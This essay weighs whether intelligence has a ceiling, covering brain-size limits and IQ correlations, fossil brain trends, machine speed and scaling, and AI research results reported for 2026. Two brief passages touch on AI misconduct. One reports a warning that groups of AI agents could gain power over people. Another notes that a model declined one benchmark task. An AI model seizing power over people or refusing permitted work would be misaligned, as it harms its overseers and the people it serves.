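In this model, the brain is limited by how long signals take to get from one part to another. A signal needs about 2 ms to cross a synapse, the junction between two neurons. If each neuron connects to about 10,000 others, a signal can get between any two parts of the brain in about four steps, and crossing those synapses takes about as long as travelling the width of a 10 cm brain. If each neuron had only two connections, the signal would need 50 steps, which would take 100 ms. If every neuron connected directly to every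 other, one step would be enough, but the brain would be 100 metres across and the signal would take ten seconds. The real brain is close to the best compromise between synapse delays and travel time.

There are good reasons to distrust the paper by Cochrane and colleagues. They put the brain's power use at 50 watts, over three times Hofman's figure, and say that white matter, the insulated wiring, fills 90% of the brain, compared with about 35% in Hofman's account. They also repeat the myth that people use less than 10% of their mental capacity. Their definition of intelligence is a deeper problem. They define it roughly as how many memories a brain can compare with its surroundings in a given time, and deliberately leave out how cleverly the brain uses what it finds, so a limit on intelligence in this sense isn't obviously a limit on the ability to prove theorems.

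Hofman gets a different answer by extending trends across primates. White matter's share of the brain rises with brain size, from 9% in a pygmy marmoset to about 35% in humans, and would reach about half in a 3,000 cc brain. In Hofman's model, the parts below the cortex, such as the cerebellum, are largest in a brain of about 3,500 cc, two to three times the size of ours. Beyond that size, the cortex and its wiring crowd them out, and at 8,750 cc there would be no room for them. He takes 3,500 cc as the size with the greatest processing capacity and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum. But the volume below the cortex is an odd measure of processing capacity, and the curve extends far beyond the largest primate brain anyone has measured.

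The two papers give different estimates of how much the brain could improve. Cochrane and colleagues say it is within 10–20% of its maximum, which would allow an improvement of 25% at most. Their own graph puts the brain 20–30% below the best level, which it would reach at about twice its present volume, so it could improve by up to 43%. Hofman puts the brain at two-thirds of its maximum, so it could improve by 50%, which is still modest for a brain two and a half times the size.

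Fox gives no maximum. Laughlin told him he doubts there is a hard limit like the speed of light and thinks diminishing returns are more likely. The article also explains that rodent neurons get larger as the brain does, so a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45 kg brain. Most primate neurons hardly grow with brain size, and ours fit into 1.4 kg. Someone who knew only rodents could have calculated a ceiling far below the human level. Hofman acknowledges that his limit also assumes the brain keeps its present design.

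### How much does size matter?

Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. One of the two papers they cite, a meta-analysis from 2005, found 0.33, and later estimates are mostly lower. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and got 0.24. Depending on which studies they included and how they analysed them, the figure ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They think selective publication has inflated even these estimates somewhat. An earlier reanalysis of a smaller set of studies concluded that the true figure would be about 0.4 with the best intelligence tests, so Bostrom's number has some support, but it is at the top of the range of estimates.

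Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence in middle-aged and older people. They used a single large sample, which avoids combining studies that measured different things. One standard deviation of brain volume in that sample is about 111 cc, nearly a tenth of the average brain. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, people with brains that much larger would score about 4 points higher on average, or 6 points if the correlation were 0.4.

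The link between brain size and cognitive ability is probably partly causal. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* (2023) uses inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, and estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the volume inside the skull raises cognitive ability by 0.22 standard deviations. It also finds that cognitive ability affects brain structure.

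But brain size doesn't fully determine intelligence, even among people. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. If brain size and intelligence have a correlation of 0.276, that difference would predict a gap of almost 6 IQ points. Cox and colleagues report little or no sex difference in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must make up for the difference in volume. We also can't use a correlation among living people to predict the intelligence of someone with Hofman's 3,500 cc brain, which would be 21 standard deviations larger than average.

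An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, but 97% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Its neurons are also larger and further apart than ours, so signals have further to travel. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist quoted in Scientific American, says that across species only the number of neurons in the cortex, together with their speed, tracks intelligence closely. He thinks whales have the same handicap as elephants. Elephants and whales do show that a mammal with a big enough body can feed and give birth to a brain several times the size of ours.

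Cochrane and colleagues mention that Neanderthals had brain cavities up to 20% larger than ours and still died out, but extinction is a poor test of intelligence, and the size comparison depends on which humans are used. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give an average of 1,415 cc for Neanderthals and 1,499 cc for *Homo sapiens* of the Upper Paleolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. A better example is *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, which made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cc, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

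### Had the human brain stopped growing?

In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) finds that brain size in the fossil record was fairly steady from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed steady again until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. A bodily limit on brain size should have produced another plateau just before farming began, but Gingerich doesn't find one.

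This counts against the idea that the pelvis or the food supply had stopped the brain's growth long before farming. It isn't decisive, because Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, which could hide a levelling-off near the end. During the middle plateau, the brain seemed to have reached a limit for 800,000 years, but then it started growing again. This second rise began not long after the fires at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, so it fits the cooking hypothesis better than the first rise does. Tattersall and colleagues add that brains grew independently and intermittently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, so a single smooth curve can mislead.

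Over the past 10,000 years, the average human brain shrank by about 10%, or 100–150 cc, according to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*. Bodies got smaller too, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that brains shrank by more than this would explain, at a time when farming might have been expected to make them grow further. Farming fed more people without necessarily feeding each person better, so the shrinkage is weak evidence about how plentiful food affects brain size.

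The decrease in human brain size since the Upper Paleolithic does not fit easily with the claim that the body limits the brain to its present size. Upper Paleolithic women gave birth to children who grew larger brains than ours, and fed them by hunting and gathering. Their somewhat bigger bodies would have helped, but something other than the birth canal or the food supply probably caused the later decrease. Perhaps the benefits of the extra tissue no longer outweighed its drawbacks, or perhaps better wiring let a smaller brain do the same work.

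## Whether machines without these limits can be more intelligent

Anyone who thinks machines can go far beyond people needs evidence about machines, and by late 2026 there is quite a lot of it.

### Faster thought

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare neurons with transistors, the switches in a computer chip. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron can fire about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor is about ten million times as fast as a neuron.

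A single switch can't do the work of a whole spike, the pulse a neuron sends when it fires, so Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand switches per spike, one after another. A machine would still be 10⁷ / 10³ = 10,000 times faster than a brain. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

The thousand switches cover the spike but not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many switches that calculation takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in series, because brains do most of their work in parallel. Another thousand would halve the machine's speed advantage to a factor of 5,000. Even a million switches per spike would leave the machine ten times as fast as a person.

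Memory may be a bigger problem than switching. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience, notes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that graphics chips can do arithmetic 100 to 1,000 times faster than they can move data to and from memory. A machine that had to wait for memory at every step could lose much of its advantage.

The example also depends on somebody knowing which computation to run, and it offers only faster thought of the same kind. The machine would need about 18 days to solve a problem that would take a person 500 years, but extra speed wouldn't help with a problem that no person could ever solve. So the example is a good argument against a ceiling on what a mind can work out in a lifetime, but not against a ceiling on what a humanlike mind could ever understand.

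### More hardware

A brain has to fit in a skull, but a company can connect as many chips as it can buy, power and cool, and spread one model across them. Researchers can measure what the extra computing power buys. As they train a language model with more of it, the model's average error in predicting text falls roughly as

L = L₀ + a / C^α

where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are constants. L₀ is the error that would remain however large C became, because text is partly unpredictable. If α is 0.15, for example, doubling the computing power removes about 10% of the avoidable error, and removing half of it takes about 100 times the computing power. The formula doesn't tell us how much more intelligent a model becomes when its error falls.

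*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to intelligence by having AI models choose machine-learning experiments. It tested one model, Claude Opus 5.0, with four amounts of thinking. The more the model thought, the less computing power its experiments needed to reach a given result. The most demanding setting, which made the model keep thinking while it waited for results, was 1.38 times as efficient as the next and cost 53% more, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did about as well at a lower cost, so a better model can be worth more than extra thinking.

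Machines face diminishing returns, as brains do. But an AI company can respond by using 100 times as much hardware, which evolution could not have done with a brain.

Large machines have their own problems with heat and distance. If a solid block of computing parts becomes twice as wide, it produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. Spreading the parts out makes cooling easier but means signals have to travel further.

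A signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 cm of brain along a thin insulated axon. Light in an optical fibre travels about 2,000 km in that time, so a machine that thought at human speed could be 2,000 km wide with delays no longer than a brain's. If it thought 10,000 times faster, its delays would have to be 10,000 times shorter, and it could be only 200 metres wide. Machines therefore have to trade size against speed too, but even at that speed one could be the size of a large building.

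Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell thinks this estimate is badly wrong and that the brain is close to the best efficiency a conventional computer could reach. One reader replied that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". At the 15 watts that Hofman gives for a human brain, a one-gigawatt power station could power about 67 million human brains. Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, the energy use would make machine intelligence expensive to run but would not stop it at the human level.

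Cannell doesn't think AI would stop at human level either, but he expects superintelligence to need far more training than human-level AI. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a follow-up, disputes the idea that AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilization's in a matter of days.

### Whales, elephants and a lifetime of data

In forum comments, Cannell makes an argument that bears more directly on the ceiling. Whales, elephants and humans evolved large brains separately, and he says growth stopped at around 100 to 200 billion neurons in each case. A blue whale's brain is such a tiny share of its body that the whale could support trillions of neurons with almost no extra burden on its body. If whales never evolved that many, perhaps more neurons bring little benefit.

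This seriously challenges the idea that bodily costs stopped brain growth. A study described in Genetic Literacy Project's *The bigger the animal, the bigger its brain?* lends the challenge some support. The researchers were surprised to find that the high energy cost of brains did not explain why brain size falls behind body size in some large animals.

The number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence than brain size, and an elephant has only about 5.6 billion, roughly a third as many as a human. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, may have 37 billion, more than twice as many as a human. By this measure, the three lineages did not stop at the same point, and nobody has shown that they have stopped at all. If whale brains have stopped growing, the reason may be that whales have little use for more intelligence, since they have no hands and few chances to use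 tools. That would not tell us what a larger brain could do. If the reason were slow signals instead, machines would be less constrained because their signals are much faster.

Cannell has also argued that the human brain is too big for the amount it can learn in a lifetime. He bases this on "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between a larger network and more training data. By that rule, a network as large as the brain should be trained on far more data than one person ever sees.

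As another forum user pointed out, a rule for language models may not apply to brains. Evolution did not select for the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, and nobody knows how to convert synapses and years of experience into the units the rule uses. Even if the rule does apply, it shows only that more data would help more than extra neurons, which could still be useful.

The argument for an intelligence ceiling is even weaker for machines, because lifespan also limits how much a person can learn, and a machine can train on many lifetimes' worth of data. Cannell estimates that a person thinks at the equivalent of about 10 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or about 10 billion over 30 years. He puts GPT-3's training data at about 50 human lifetimes and GPT-4's at perhaps 1,000, but notes that GPT-4 still seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems.

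### Culture, experiments and chance

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the same forum, argues that people overrate individual brains, because a person copies from others almost everything that makes them seem cleverer than a chimpanzee, including language and counting. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, even though they are awkward for arithmetic, and the better system came from outside Europe. On this view, a single very intelligent machine, like a single very intelligent person, could not get far ahead of the culture that taught it.

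The essay may well be right about how much we owe to culture. But if people with the same brains can keep becoming more capable as their culture improves, the present human level is not a ceiling even for humans. Machines can also build up knowledge together, and can copy what one of them has learned far more easily than a person can teach a student. The essay accepts this, and warns that groups of AI agents could develop their own culture and gain power over people.

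Its argument about experiments is harder to answer. The AI AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could practice by playing unlimited games against itself. Experiments on the physical world can't be repeated so freely. Physicists once made discoveries with experiments in their back yards, and now they need machines that cost billions. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster would spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

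The need to run experiments limits how fast a machine could make discoveries in some fields. Better scientists can still learn faster, because they can choose more informative experiments and draw more from each result, and so need fewer experiments.

Chance sets a firmer limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some outcomes are so unpredictable that people already forecast them about as well as possible. For example, they expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting elections.

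Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure such a limit. They asked models to predict the results of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and repeated 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the results varied by luck. A forecaster who repeated the last result would have an average error of 0.608 on their scale, of which luck accounts for at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between those two figures. The study included no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether people are closer to the limit.

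Some mathematical problems have exact limits. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians have long tried to find the smallest possible ω. Google DeepMind lowered the best known ω to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, so no mind could lower the exponent further with such a method. This ceiling is real, but it applies to one particular problem and was well beyond anything people or machines had reached by the summer of 2026.

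Other problems may be too hard for anyone to solve soon. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

### What AI systems did in 2026

Nine days earlier, Fortnow had written on the same blog about a closely related problem that AI did solve. It concerns two quantities calculated from an n × n grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Those signs make many terms cancel, so a computer can find the determinant quickly. Nobody knew a quick way to find the permanent, and since the late 1970s theorists had tried to prove that there isn't one.

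In November 2026, Anthropic released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. A computer has checked every step. One of the main human research programmes on the problem relied on algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none. It combines an idea from Volker Strassen with two older kinds of argument.

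If the best human mathematicians were at the ceiling of mathematical ability, we wouldn't expect machines to solve problems those mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 40 years. The proof doesn't show that people could never have found it. Proving theorems is also the kind of work where AI has the greatest advantage, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment, much as AlphaGo Zero could check who had won.

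TasteVal is useful here because its tasks require experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in machine learning, with at least two experts on each problem. The experts and models chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer did the coding for all. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single graphics chip. A model that took 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score would count as twice as efficient.

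By this measure, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It declined one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

The trend may be more informative than the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Progress sped up as scores approached 1, whereas a ceiling at the expert level should have slowed it. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing power they used, rose more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

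TasteVal gives the models a clear score to improve, which most research doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 AI solutions they classified or in any of the human ones, so the test can't show whether models or humans are better at inventing things.

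It also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth studying. Anthropic has a separate test, TASTE, of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the correct answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those answers 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so even a perfect score couldn't show that it had surpassed them.

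The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9–21.3% for the three other models it lists. The model still did worse than a professional on most of these projects, in the same month that AI proved VP ≠ VNP. That is a gap in general ability, but the score is rising too fast to suggest a ceiling. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025.
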